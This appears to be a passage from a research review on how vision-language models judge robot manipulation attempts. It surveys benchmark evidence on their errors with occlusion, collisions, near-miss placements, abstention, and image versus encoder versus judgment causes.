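*RoboReward* examines such errors more closely by separately asking Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to describe in detail each of the three videos mentioned earlier that it had misjudged, two of a drawer and one of a toy monkey.

In the first video, the gripper failed to grasp the drawer handle and dropped to the right of it, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. The model's description correctly listed the wooden box, the black handle and a can of green beans in the background. It then stated that the fingers closed around the handle and that the arm pulled back, "dragging the wooden box with it by the handle." Neither the grasp nor the pull happened. The description also does not mention the drawer sliding open, so it would not have justified full marks even if it had been accurate.

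The second video shows the opened drawer that scored only 2. The model's description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, "appearing ready to grasp it," and left out the opening. The researchers conclude that the model tracks late events poorly. Frame sampling may also explain the omission. The description gives the time of the last frame as three seconds, so if the model received one frame per second, it had very few or no images of the opening.

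The third video also scored 5. In its last frame, the gripper appears to hold the toy monkey above the towel, but the model described the gripper lowering the toy and placing it on the towel. Qwen3.8-27B made the same kind of error, treating a held object as released, when it accepted cubes that the gripper still held above their goal.

In all three cases, the model identified the objects correctly but got the decisive event wrong. The researchers suggest that it fills in a typical sequence of actions from partial evidence. This explanation fits the first and third videos, where the description continues to the usual successful ending, but not the second, where the description stops too early. The descriptions and scores came from separate requests, so the descriptions may not reflect how the model arrived at its scores.

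The three videos were chosen as examples of errors, so they don't show how often the model makes them. Across the 2,831 examples in the *RoboReward* test, its scores were off by an average of 0.91 points on the five-point scale. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69.

### Collisions with the robot's body

Models asked whether a robot has bumped into something tend to miss real contact rather than report contact that didn't happen. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) simulated a mobile robot sharing a home with a person. Their benchmark, TouchSafeBench, takes its reference labels from the simulator's record of contact. One of its two tasks has 450 short clips, split equally among safe movement, collisions with the surroundings and collisions with the person.

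GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 judged clips with several camera arrangements and image types. On average, the models recognized 21% of collisions with walls or furniture and 39% of collisions with the person. They judged more than three quarters of the safe clips correctly. When a wall filled the view of the camera on the robot's arm, the models often found another explanation for the closeness. In effect, they accepted a collision only if the image showed one surface passing into another, which solid objects do not do.

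Relying on what usually happens could explain both these errors and the imagined grasps, even though the two seem to contradict each other. A gripper that closes at a handle usually grips it, and a robot that passes a wall usually does not hit it. Neither study tested this explanation.

TouchSafeBench also tests whether the models make errors because flat images lack depth. It gives them depth images, in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface. With two cameras, GPT-5.5's average F1 score over the three classes was 0.51 with color images, and adding depth images did not improve it. With depth images alone, the score was 0.38. To use the distances in a depth image, a model would also have to work out where the robot's body was relative to the camera.

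A human expert judged some of the same clips. With two cameras, the expert's F1 score for collisions with the surroundings was 0.34, about the same as GPT-5.5's 0.35, partly because light contact left no visible trace. With four cameras, the expert reached 0.60 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.43. The expert always worked with two cameras first, so practice may account for some of the expert's improvement. Still, the comparison suggests that two cameras often failed to capture the evidence, and that the model made less use of the evidence from four cameras than the expert did.

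## What do they report when the deciding object is hidden?

The models usually give a definite answer anyway, and sometimes they describe an object that no image shows. Recent models decline to answer more often when the instructions allow it, but researchers have tested this mainly on everyday videos and rendered rooms, not on robot recordings.

Occlusion happens when one thing blocks the camera's view of another. It is hard to avoid in manipulation because a gripper has to close around the object it grasps. The wall of a bowl can also hide an apple from a low camera, and a closed drawer hides the toy inside it.

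A careful observer would check earlier frames. If a toy was in a drawer before the drawer closed and nothing took it out, the toy is still there. Another camera can also help. If one view shows clear space between the gripper and the object, the gripper is not holding it. If the two overlap in the image, the gripper may or may not be holding the object. In 2017, human evaluators accepted a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. One view of a gap therefore outweighs several views of an overlap. If the outcome is still unclear after checking every frame and view, the observer should say so.

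### The grapes and the apple

Two FailBench recordings show judges making different kinds of mistakes. In the first, a robot arm is putting food in a box. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, received images of the start and end of the attempt from three outside cameras, six images in total. From one camera the grapes appear to be in the gripper, but the other two show them on the table, and the gripper never closed. The judge wrote that the "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws" and answered "success".

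The second is the kitchen video with the dropped apple. The apple falls about 63 seconds in and appears in no later frame, yet Gemma 4 31B reported seeing it in the bowl while checking its own answer.

The model's description of the grapes fits one image but contradicts two others, so the model failed to reconcile the views. The description of the apple fits none of the images. Occlusion doesn't explain this error, because the later frames show that the bowl is empty. The model could have avoided the error without noticing the fall. An extra camera would not necessarily have prevented either error, since the model judging the grapes already had two views that showed its description was wrong.

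Navasardyan and colleagues see both cases as part of a general tendency to report success. They found the cases by reading through errors informally, so the cases do not show how common either fault is.

The first fault also occurs in models that control robots. In *World Action Agent* (2026), an agent about to grasp a pudding box judged that both fingers were lined up with the box's sides, but the side view showed the box off to one side. The gripper closed on nothing. The agent recognized this in the next images, but similar failed grasps used up its remaining attempts.

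### Inferring what is out of view

Controlled tests can distinguish whether a model notices that something blocks the view from whether it can work out what happens behind it. Bagdonaviciute and Vineet (2025), in *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models*, tested six older models on three sets of physics videos. In two of the sets, Physion and Physion++, an object such as a red cone moves toward a goal, and the model has to say whether it reaches the goal. They added three perception questions, about the moving object, the goal, and any object that blocks the view or any hole that affects the motion. They also asked two questions about motion and spatial relations.

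Passing the perception questions made little difference to how well the models predicted outcomes. When a video stopped before the outcome, GPT-4o was right 56.0% of the time if it had passed all three questions and 54.4% if it had not. OpenAI's o1 was right 54.1% and 50.8% of the time. Passing both physics questions made a larger difference for o1, which was right 60.1% of the time if it had passed them and 48.6% if it had not. Evidently, a model could notice an obstacle and still be unable to use it in a prediction.

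The researchers also note that GPT-4o passed all five questions in only 20.6% of the videos it judged correctly. This is weaker evidence of lucky or shortcut answers, because a model that rarely passes all five will have a low percentage however it reached its correct judgments. In the third set, CLEVRER, objects collide and some questions ask what would have happened otherwise. GPT-4o described the events about as well when it got those questions wrong (54.1%) as when it got them right (59.1%). CLEVRER had no separate question about occlusion.

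Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, tested inference about hidden objects more directly. They took 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, covered part of each pattern with a black box, and asked for the total number, assuming that the pattern continued behind the box. For a true count y and an answer ŷ, the error is

100 × |y − ŷ| / (y + ŷ)

In one example, GPT-4o counted 16 bread rolls where there were 20, an error of 11%. Its average error was 13.3% on the original photographs and 14.8% when a box covered part of each one. Qwen2-VL-7B's average error rose much more, from 19.0% to 29.3%. On a sample of 100 covered photographs, three students had an average error of 3.8%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-4o.

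Much of GPT-4o's error came from miscounting the objects it could see. When the researchers supplied the coordinates of the visible objects as text, its error on the covered photographs fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Adding the coordinates of the hidden objects reduced it to 2.9%.

A model could score well on CAPTURe and still be a poor judge of robots, because the right answer in CAPTURe is always that the pattern continues. In a failed rollout, the usual pattern breaks. For example, the robot picks up the apple and moves toward the bowl, but the apple never arrives. A judge that assumes the most likely ending when it can't see the object will get these cases wrong.

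### Keeping track of a covered object

Sometimes the evidence is in the video, but only in earlier frames. The shell game tests this by hiding a ball under one of several identical cups and then swapping the cups. If each swap t is a rule σₜ that gives the new position for every old one, the ball's position is

pₜ = σₜ(pₜ₋₁)

A ball hidden under the left cup moves to the middle when the left and middle cups swap, and then to the right when the middle and right cups swap. Because the cups hide the ball, no single frame shows where it ends up.

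Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, made 100 such videos, half with cups and half with cards, each with three objects and five swaps. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34%, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. It had scored 80% on an existing set of real cup games, but many of those could be solved without tracking, for instance because the cups were transparent or looked different from each other. On the 65 videos in that set with three identical cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%.

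Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, repeated the test with newer models and added longer games:

| Model | Way of answering | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | directly | 32% | 38% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | after reasoning | 96% | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol | directly | 30% | 26% | 32% |
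| GPT-6 Sol | after reasoning | 84% | 92% | 78% |

Reasoning helps because the model can write down each position and build on it. A model that answers directly has to combine all the swaps within a fixed number of layers. Ye and colleagues observed this limit in a version of Qwen3.5-4B they trained on the game. The ball's position became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, and after about ten swaps no layers were left.

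Robots rarely shuffle identical cups. A cup game without swaps is more like a robot task in which a toy sits in a closed drawer, and most of the models that Liu and Lee tested solved it almost perfectly. The exceptions, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, often found the right cup but then described a long series of swaps that never happened. They were almost always right when asked where the ball had been at the start. As with the apple, the models reported events that are typical of such videos but did not happen in this one.

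A model that loses track of an object can also judge or handle the wrong one. The agent in *World Action Agent* had to fetch a patterned bowl from a cabinet, but it lost track of the bowl, approached a different one on the stove and later tried to grasp a ramekin.

### Can a judge answer "cannot tell"?

FailBench accepts only success or failure, so a judge has to choose one even when its output is uncertain. One written trace from Gemma 4 31B includes the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the drawer's opening. The trace leaves this unresolved, but the model still labeled the attempt a success.

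Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, offered models a way out. They rendered indoor scenes and placed an obstacle between the camera and a target object. They measured visibility as the number of target pixels in view divided by the number in view without the obstacle, and counted a target as fully hidden below 5%. The models then answered multiple-choice questions about its position, distance and size, with "Cannot determine" as an option. These are the results for four of the eight models:

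| Model | Correct when the image sufficed | Chose "Cannot determine" when it did not |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| Random answers | 32.3% | 23.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge on FailBench, gave a definite answer to almost half of the questions that could not be answered from the image. The models generally did well when asked whether the target was visible, so they could often detect that it was hidden but did not conclude that the question was unanswerable. Telling GPT-5 mini to check visibility before answering raised its score on the unanswerable questions from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its score on the answerable ones from 66.2% to 54.7%.

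A related test used camera angles that made the smaller of two objects look larger. When asked to pick the most informative of five other views, GPT-5.4 did so in 70.9% of cases. In another version, it first had to answer correctly or decline, and it could choose a view only after declining. It succeeded in 28.5% of these cases, about the same as random answers, and seldom recognized that it needed another view.

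Newer models do better when they have explicit permission to decline. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,721 questions about videos of everyday activities. Some videos show the answer, some contain only clues that narrow it down, and some contain nothing relevant. The researchers asked each question once plainly and once with permission to answer, guess or decline.

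| Response | GPT-6.1 Terra, plain | GPT-6.1 Terra, with permission | Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | Gemini 3.8 Flash, with permission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Declined when nothing relevant was visible | 47.9% | 78.0% | 39.4% | 86.2% |
| Gave a correct guess, marked as a guess, when there were only clues | 3.3% | 49.8% | 2.1% | 24.3% |

When allowed to decline, both models declined fewer than 1% of the questions that could be answered from the video. The permission therefore did little harm, unlike the visibility instructions given to GPT-5 mini. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 84% of the unanswerable questions about things out of frame or behind something else, but only 65% of those about things too small or blurred to identify. A model judging grasps often faces the second problem, when the gap that determines the answer covers only a few pixels.

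A judge's question can add to the problem by containing a possible answer, as "Did the robot put the apple in the bowl?" does. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into plain questions that could not be answered from the video, Qwen3-VL-2B adopted it in 73% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 19%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 11% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 6%.

Longer reasoning helps with the shell game, but it does not necessarily make a model more cautious. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether models that plan robot actions abstain when they should. GPT-5.4 abstained less reliably at higher reasoning levels, and model size had little effect. Another model classified GPT-5.4's errors and attributed 702 of them to treating an uncertain object as visually confirmed and planning an action with it.

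Models that judge robot attempts have been allowed to answer "undecided" mostly when comparing images. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V generally left fewer pairs undecided as the difference in progress grew. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gave two open models a similar option. For each of seven simulated tasks, the researchers took 100 images and had a model compare each one with all 100, including itself, which made 10,000 comparisons per task.

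Ovis2-16B judged four of the tasks. It chose "no preference" 0 to 98 times per task, although only 48 to 59% of its other answers were correct. On the two tasks where it never chose "no preference", it must have preferred one image in all 100 pairs of identical images. Qwen3-VL-8B judged the other three tasks. It chose "no preference" 563 to 707 times per task, and 60 to 75% of its other answers were correct.

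"No preference" also differs from "cannot tell". Two images may show equal progress, or the arm may hide the object in both. The researchers note that one fixed camera can make the correct preference impossible to determine, but because both situations get the same label, the label doesn't show when this has happened.

Running a judge repeatedly may not reveal its uncertainty either. *VISOR* (2026) had a Gemini and a GPT model assess robot recordings from four tasks. Both showed almost no uncertainty and gave very stable answers across runs, but the judges often missed unstable grasps, slight collisions and brief losses of control.

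A judge can also decline too often, as GPT-6 Astra did when it judged single actions without information about their purpose. To measure whether a judge declines at the right times, researchers would need robot recordings in which they know how much of the deciding object each camera shows. None of these studies gives a current model both such recordings and a "cannot tell" option.

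## Why do near-misses and small placement errors pass as successes?

A near-miss usually involves the right object, the right kind of movement and almost the right place, so a judge can identify everything in the picture and still overlook the difference that made the attempt fail. General-purpose VLMs are poor at judging such small differences. When researchers showed Gemini 3 pairs of images from eight simulated robot tasks, it picked the image showing more progress 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

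### How small the difference can be

The margin between success and failure depends on the task. A cup can stand almost anywhere on a plate, but *VLA-Precision* (2026) describes insertion tasks that allow a position error of only 0.25 to 0.35 millimeters and, in the strictest case, a rotation error of 0.3 degrees. In a picture 896 pixels wide that shows a table one meter wide, 0.3 millimeters covers about a quarter of a pixel. A rotation of 0.3 degrees is just as hard to see, because it moves the far end of a 50-millimeter part by only

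50 mm × sin 0.3° ≈ 0.26 mm

Other near-misses involve much larger errors but differ from a success in only one spatial relation. A toy at the mouth of a drawer may be several centimeters from where it should be, but the picture contains the same toy, drawer and arm as a success would. Only the toy's position relative to the drawer's front edge shows that it isn't inside.

A gripper misaligned by one millimeter can make a whole attempt fail, as Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*. A full recording may reveal the error later by showing an empty gripper, but a judge that must choose the robot's next action before the robot moves has no such evidence.

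### Objects and relations

A model can name a cup without working out its exact position, because a cup looks like a cup wherever it stands. But whether the cup is "on" the plate depends on where its base rests, and whether it is "upright" depends on the direction of its axis. To decide whether a toy is "in" a drawer, a model has to locate both the toy and the drawer's front edge and compare their depths.

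Guardian caught only 61% of wrong final states and placements. In an example from Pacaud and colleagues, the model recognized that a pot had moved to the right-hand burner but missed that it was above the burner instead of below it. The researchers created some of their failures by taking a successful recording and swapping a preposition in its instruction. Every object in such a recording still matches the instruction, so the judge can't detect the failure by recognizing objects alone.

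*SketchMate* (2026), a paper on robots that insert unfamiliar parts, says current VLMs are known to be weak at inferring three-dimensional relations. It adds that earlier methods of guiding robots with VLMs rely on image features several millimeters across, many times the tolerance of a tight insertion.

Policies make similar mistakes when they control a robot. In *Spa-Bench* (2026), robots had to place one object in a given relation to another. In 32 of 39 failures by the policies π0.5 and MolmoAct2, the robot approached the right object but did not achieve the requested relation. *RoboBuilder* (2026) tests assembly and measures the overlap between the result and the goal as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover. GPT-6 Astra reached 40.4% in its best reported setup. Two equal cubes overlap this much when one is shifted sideways by about 42% of its width.

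Both benchmarks show the kind of failure that judges have to assess, though neither tests judges. As policies get better at choosing the right object, more of their remaining failures may be errors in exact placement.

### The Robot Critics study

Sudhakar and colleagues, at Columbia University and the Toyota Research Institute, wanted a VLM that could act as a critic, comparing possible outcomes of a robot's next movement and picking the best. They tested this by showing a model two images and a description of the task, then asking which image showed more progress.

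To train the critic, they needed many pairs with known answers. They first trained a policy for each of eight tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen where a robot moves objects between places such as a counter, a sink and a stove. They then ran each policy repeatedly from 30 starting states and collected successes and failures that had begun in the same way. If sₜ is the image at step t of a success and fₜ is the image at step t of the matching failure, the pairs were

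(sₜ, sₜ₊ₗ) with l = 4, 8, 12 or 16, and (fₜ, sₜ)

In each pair, the second image counts as the better one. The critic learns what gradual progress looks like from pairs within a successful rollout, and how this particular policy goes wrong from pairs that match a failure with a success. Because the failed and successful rollouts start from the same state, the critic can't just learn to favor certain starting positions. The method needs only one label per rollout, success or failure, and it produced about 21,000 pairs per task.

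The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these pairs and tested it on rollouts they had held back. They compared it with Gemini 3 and two methods for scoring progress, ROVER and ProgressLM. ROVER prompts a VLM to divide a video into subtasks, and ProgressLM is a fine-tuned model that scores each image.

| Model or method | Simulated tasks | Real-robot tasks | Simulated tasks new to the critic |
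|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 | 54.7% | 55.4% | – |
| ProgressLM | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.1% |
| ROVER | 72.1% | 62.9% | 53.3% |
| Critic trained on successes only | 88.6% | – | – |
| Critic trained on successes and failures | 93.6% | 90.0% | 74.0% |

The critic's 93.6% accuracy implies that most of the image pairs contained enough evidence for a correct answer. However, the critic had trained on the same tasks and the same policy's mistakes, and Gemini 3 had not. The critic's accuracy fell to 74.0% on six tasks that were new to it, all involving doors, drawers or a sink spout.

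The researchers describe Gemini 3's low score of 54.7% as its accuracy at telling success from failure, but the test also includes pairs of images from within a single success. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of near-misses that Gemini 3 would accept as a judge. If the researchers built the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, some have no visible answer. For example, a success and its matching failure look the same at the first step.

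Gemini 3's accuracy varied by task. It was highest (70.6%) for moving objects from the counter to a cabinet and lowest (39.8%) for moving them from the counter to the stove, and it was below 43% on three of the eight tasks. Accuracy that far below the 50% expected from guessing suggests that something in those scenes regularly led the model to choose the wrong image, although the many pairs came from few rollouts.

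The researchers then varied the time between the two images. When the images were more than seven seconds apart, the earlier progress-scoring methods were right 73% of the time on average. When the images were about one to five seconds apart, their accuracy fell to 56%, while the new critic's fell by only 2%. This comparison covered ROVER and ProgressLM but not Gemini 3. The results suggest that a method can look competent on clearly separated stages of a task and still be close to guessing on small steps.

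Training the critic only on successes lowered its overall accuracy by just five points, to 88.6%, but its accuracy on pairs that compared a failure with a success dropped by 26%. It had learned to recognize progress but not this policy's mistakes. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that general-purpose VLMs may have a similar gap, because most robot recordings on the internet show successes.

The real-robot data came from an existing collection of eight tasks, including slicing an apple and installing a bicycle rotor. Two or three policies had attempted each task from 50 starting states, and people had labeled the outcomes. The researchers trained the critic on 40 of these starting states and tested it on the other ten. It scored at least 88% on six tasks, but only 76.3% on turning a mug right side up and 77.8% on putting a kiwi in the center of the table. The mug task depends on orientation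 and the kiwi task on exact position, so both may remain difficult to judge even after training, though ten starting states per task are too few to be sure.

### When the critic chose the robot's actions

Sudhakar and colleagues also let a critic guide the robot. At each decision, the policy proposed 100 possible movements, and the system kept five that differed from one another. A video model predicted the final image for each. The critic, now a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, compared all ten pairs of images, and the robot began the movement that won the most comparisons. The system then repeated the process.

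On real robots, successes in 50 trials rose from 23 to 32 for stacking a cup on a block, from 11 to 16 for picking up a Lego brick, and from 6 to 8 for putting the brick in a bowl among other objects. The average gain was 11 percentage points, but with 50 trials per task, the two extra successes at putting the brick in the bowl could easily be chance. In a fourth task, pushing a bowl onto a mat, the average overlap with the target area rose from 0.14 to 0.32. A critic trained only on successes brought almost no benefit, with 12 successes at picking up the brick and 6 at putting it in the bowl.

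In simulation, the average success rate over 18 tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%, with large differences between tasks:

| Simulated task | Policy alone | With the critic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Turn on an electric kettle | 34.8% | 62.0% |
| Close a toaster oven door | 35.6% | 62.3% |
| Slide a dishwasher rack | 30.0% | 53.0% |
| Move an object from the toaster to the counter | 78.0% | 72.9% |
| Move an object from the counter to the stove | 69.6% | 56.8% |
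| Move an object from the sink to the counter | 88.8% | 75.7% |

The success rate fell on four of the five tasks that required picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, although one of the drops was less than a point. The largest gains came on tasks involving doors, racks and switches. The simulator rendered the possible outcomes here, so faulty video prediction can't explain the drops. They may be partly due to the policy already succeeding often at those four tasks, which left fewer failures to train the critic on. But the success rate for closing the fridge door rose with similarly few failures.

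On the real robots, the video model sometimes showed the gripper holding the brick when the real gripper then missed it, and no critic can detect a failure that its image doesn't show. Generating the five videos took about 25 seconds on eight data-center processors, while the critic's comparisons took about one second. A judge that labels finished recordings avoids both the video model's errors and the delay.

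### The right object in the wrong state

Judges can detect position and orientation errors when they are obvious enough. Gemma 4 31B caught at least 17 of FailBench's 20 deliberate position or orientation errors, although natural errors are often smaller.

A judge may also check the robot's movement without checking the state of the objects. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges accepted attempts in which a bowl was upside down for the whole recording or a knife lay across the opening. Success was impossible from the start, but the robot had made the requested movement.

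Sometimes a robot moves the object to its goal but causes damage on the way, for example by knocking over a glass. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the researchers ask. *RoboReward* scores the final state against the instruction, and "put the cup on the plate" doesn't mention the glass. Even when researchers ask about harm directly, as in the RoboGrade tests, VLMs grade it much less reliably than task success.

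*Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a simple success label leaves out. Ten experts graded recordings of real robots from 1 to 10, based on whether the robot completed the task, how smoothly it moved, how long it took, and whether it visibly hit or dropped anything. The graded set has more than 6,000 recordings, 37.4% of them failures.

The researchers used rank correlation to compare different labels with the average expert grade. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the recordings in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. A single expert's grades had a correlation of 0.91 with the other experts' grades, while the success label had a correlation of only 0.53 with the average expert grade.

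Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a label with two values can't reproduce a ten-point scale. If a share p of the recordings are failures and every failure has a lower grade than every success, the rank correlation is about

√(3p(1 − p))

For p = 0.374 this gives 0.84. The measured 0.53 is far lower, so the experts must have graded some failures above some successes. Presumably a smooth attempt that barely misses can get a higher grade than a success with several retries and a collision.

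The untrained VLM InternVL3.5-4B could not reproduce these grades. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.01, and it judged success correctly only 56.2% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B produced no usable answers. Both models are small, so these results are weak evidence about what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 could do.

Fine-tuning made a large difference. The researchers' fine-tuned evaluator reached a correlation of 0.81 with the expert grades and judged success correctly 90.6% of the time. It combined four neighboring frames in each image to show more of the movement. It also received a written summary of how much the speed and acceleration of the robot's joints varied, so it didn't have to judge smoothness from the video alone. On 50 recordings with unfamiliar tasks and robot arms, its correlation with the expert grades was 0.71, and it judged success correctly 80% of the time.

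### When the instruction sets no tolerance

Some near-misses are accepted because the instruction is ambiguous, not because the model misperceives the scene. "Put the kiwi in the center of the table" doesn't specify how far from the center the kiwi may be, so two careful people could label the same result differently. "Left of the plate" can also be ambiguous, because the robot and the camera may face different ways. *RoboReward* resolves this by using the robot's point of view whenever the robot's base is visible.

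Its five-point scale also distinguishes "near completion", which scores 4, from "perfect completion", which scores 5. An attempt scores 4 if the robot used the right object and achieved the main spatial relation but missed one minor requirement. Small deviations in position or orientation count as minor, as does failing to release the object at the end. An attempt that misses several requirements, or one central to the task, scores 3 or less.

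Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in the center of the plate and let go". The scale would then apply roughly like this:

| Final state | Score | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| The cup stands in the center and the gripper has let go | 5 | The robot met every requirement |
| The cup stands slightly off center | 4 | Small placement error |
| The cup stands in the center but the gripper still holds it | 4 | Missing release |
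| The cup stands slightly off center and the gripper still holds it | 3 | Two missed requirements |
| The cup stands beside the plate | 3 or less | The main relation is wrong |

The scale doesn't define "small" in millimeters, so choosing between 4 and 5 still requires judgment. But the 5 that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave to the toy held above the towel is wrong on any reading of the scale, because the missing release alone would lower the score to 4.

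The judges' scores are often too imprecise to separate near completion from perfect completion. The two are one point apart, and the most accurate model in the *RoboReward* test, the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model, was off by an average of 0.67 points. Researchers who need a yes-or-no label also have to decide whether a score of 4 counts as a success. If it does, some near-misses pass even when the judge has scored them correctly.

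How researchers produce near-misses affects what a test can show. *RoboReward* makes many of its examples by pairing a successful video with a changed instruction that the video doesn't satisfy. This tests whether a model compares the instruction closely with the result. But the robot's movement is still a clean success at the original task, so a model could do well on these examples and still fail to notice when a part stops a millimeter short.

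Ambiguous instructions can't explain all the errors. In the Robot Critics test, a model only had to choose the image closer to the goal, not decide how close was close enough, and Gemini 3 still scored near 50%. In FailBench's collection of policy trials from several laboratories, the failed trials completed only about a quarter or half of the task, yet Gemini 3 Flash scored just 0.72 on the collection. Judges therefore also have trouble with failures that no reasonable tolerance would excuse.

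An unclear standard gives a judge room to favor success. In one failed stacking attempt that Navasardyan and colleagues examined, Gemma 4 31B's reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." The model looked for proof of failure, although the instruction required proof that the stack was complete.

Scoring the action and the outcome separately can make the standard for success clearer. *RoboTrustBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-generated robot videos, grades the requested action separately from task completion, and its task scale distinguishes minor deviations from full completion. With such scores, a robot that turned a bolt only halfway could get credit for the movement without the bolt being labeled as in place.

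## Do the errors come from the image, the model's vision or its judgment?

The image, the model's vision and its judgment all contribute to the errors, but how much each does is unknown, because the studies that look inside VLMs mostly used drawings and everyday photographs instead of robot recordings. The right fix depends on the cause. If the camera never recorded a detail, a better model can't recover it. A better camera may not help if the model answers "success" whenever it is unsure.

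Suppose a robot has to push a peg into a hole, the peg stops at the mouth of the hole, and the judge calls the attempt a success. There are four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same error:

| Explanation | What happened with the peg | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The image lacks the answer | The gripper hides the mouth of the hole | Train a small classifier on such images and see whether it can separate failures from successes |
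| The evidence is too small in the frame | The gap covers a few pixels of a wide shot | Show the judge only the area around the hole |
| The vision encoder discards the detail | A seated peg and a stuck one produce nearly the same vectors | Train a small classifier on the encoder's vectors |
| The judgment leans toward success | The model registers a doubt about the peg and accepts the attempt anyway | Read the model's reasoning, or change how it reasons about the same images |

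### Does the image contain the answer?

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested this in a simulator with two robot arms that either passed a cube from one to the other or inserted a peg in a socket. The arms followed a script, while Bedi varied the friction and slightly shifted and turned the object so that some attempts failed for physical reasons. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that a simple check of the arms' joint data had marked as successes. According to the simulator, 159 of the 500 insertions had failed.

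Bedi then trained a small classifier on three numbers from the final camera image: the horizontal and vertical position of the object's colored area, and its size in pixels. On 150 insertions held back for testing, the classifier caught 45 of 48 false successes (94%) and recognized 101 of 102 real successes (99%). A classifier that used only the speeds of the joints caught 65% of the false successes. Bedi considers that figure optimistic, because the simulated sensors had no noise and the differences in speed were tiny.

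The final images therefore contained enough information to identify nearly all of these failures. However, the study covers two simulated tasks with one random seed and a scripted controller. The test included only 48 failures, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 98%. In every failed insertion, the peg was not seated near the socket, which may be much easier to see than a peg one millimeter short of its full depth. The classifier had learned from hundreds of examples of the same task, and the object's color made the object easy to find. Bedi did not test a VLM, so it is unknown whether one would have identified the failures from the same images.

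Other images don't contain the answer. In the simulated home, for example, even a human expert often couldn't tell from two cameras whether the mobile robot had hit something. FailBench can't show whether images of assembly have the same problem. Four of its collections include recordings of force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only images and instructions. They suggest using force and sound to find out how much of the difficulty comes from the images.

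### Is the evidence too small?

Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether a narrower view of the scene helps. They give a model the instruction and four frames from the attempt, and it draws one rectangle around the region that should decide the outcome. The model isn't told the outcome, so the rectangle can't reveal it. The researchers crop video from fixed cameras to this rectangle and leave video from moving cameras uncropped. The judge then gets the same question and the same number of frames as it does without cropping.

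With Gemini 3 Flash both drawing the rectangles and judging, the average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. If cropping made no difference, a gap this large between the two numbers would arise by chance only about once or twice in a thousand tests. The effect varied widely between collections:

| Recordings | Full frame | Cropped |
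|---|---:|---:|
| Simulated scenes with a Google robot | 0.693 | 0.800 |
| Policy trials in several laboratories | 0.740 | 0.810 |
| Fifteen kinds of skill under human remote control | 0.655 | 0.701 |
| Assembly on a task board | 0.567 | 0.591 |
| Household scenes with artificial failures | 0.780 | 0.740 |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 0.918 | 0.873 |

The crop helped most where the picture was wide and the deciding object was small, as one would expect if size matters. But even with the crop, the judge would still misjudge about one attempt in five, and it improved little on assembly, where the evidence is often smallest.

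A crop changes two things at once, because it removes the surroundings and lets the object fill more of the picture. To separate these effects, the researchers kept Gemini's rectangles, used Gemma 4 31B as the judge, and compared three ways of presenting the same region:

| Input to Gemma 4 31B | Average of thirteen collections | Assembly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full frame | 0.768 | 0.608 |
| Full frame, blacked out outside the rectangle | 0.784 | 0.652 |
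| Crop at its original size | 0.787 | 0.634 |
| Crop enlarged to the size of the full frame | 0.774 | 0.617 |

Blacking out the surroundings helped almost as much as cropping, even though it left the object the same size. Enlarging the crop helped least. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather than magnifying the evidence, although differences of one or two points call for caution. Enlarging a picture also can't add detail that the camera didn't record. If a gap covers less than one pixel, the evidence is too small for the image to capture, and only a closer camera would help.

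The benefit also depends on which model is the judge. On the simulated scenes with a Google robot, the rectangles raised Gemini's score by almost 11 points, but Gemma's stayed at 0.727.

### Does the vision encoder discard the detail?

Two studies from 2024 attribute similar errors to different parts of the VLM. *Eyes Wide Shut?* attributes them to the vision encoder. At the time, most open VLMs used the encoder from CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions. Captions seldom mention details such as which way a dog is facing, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve them.

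The researchers searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP encoded almost identically although they looked clearly different. They measured the similarity of two vectors u and v as

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

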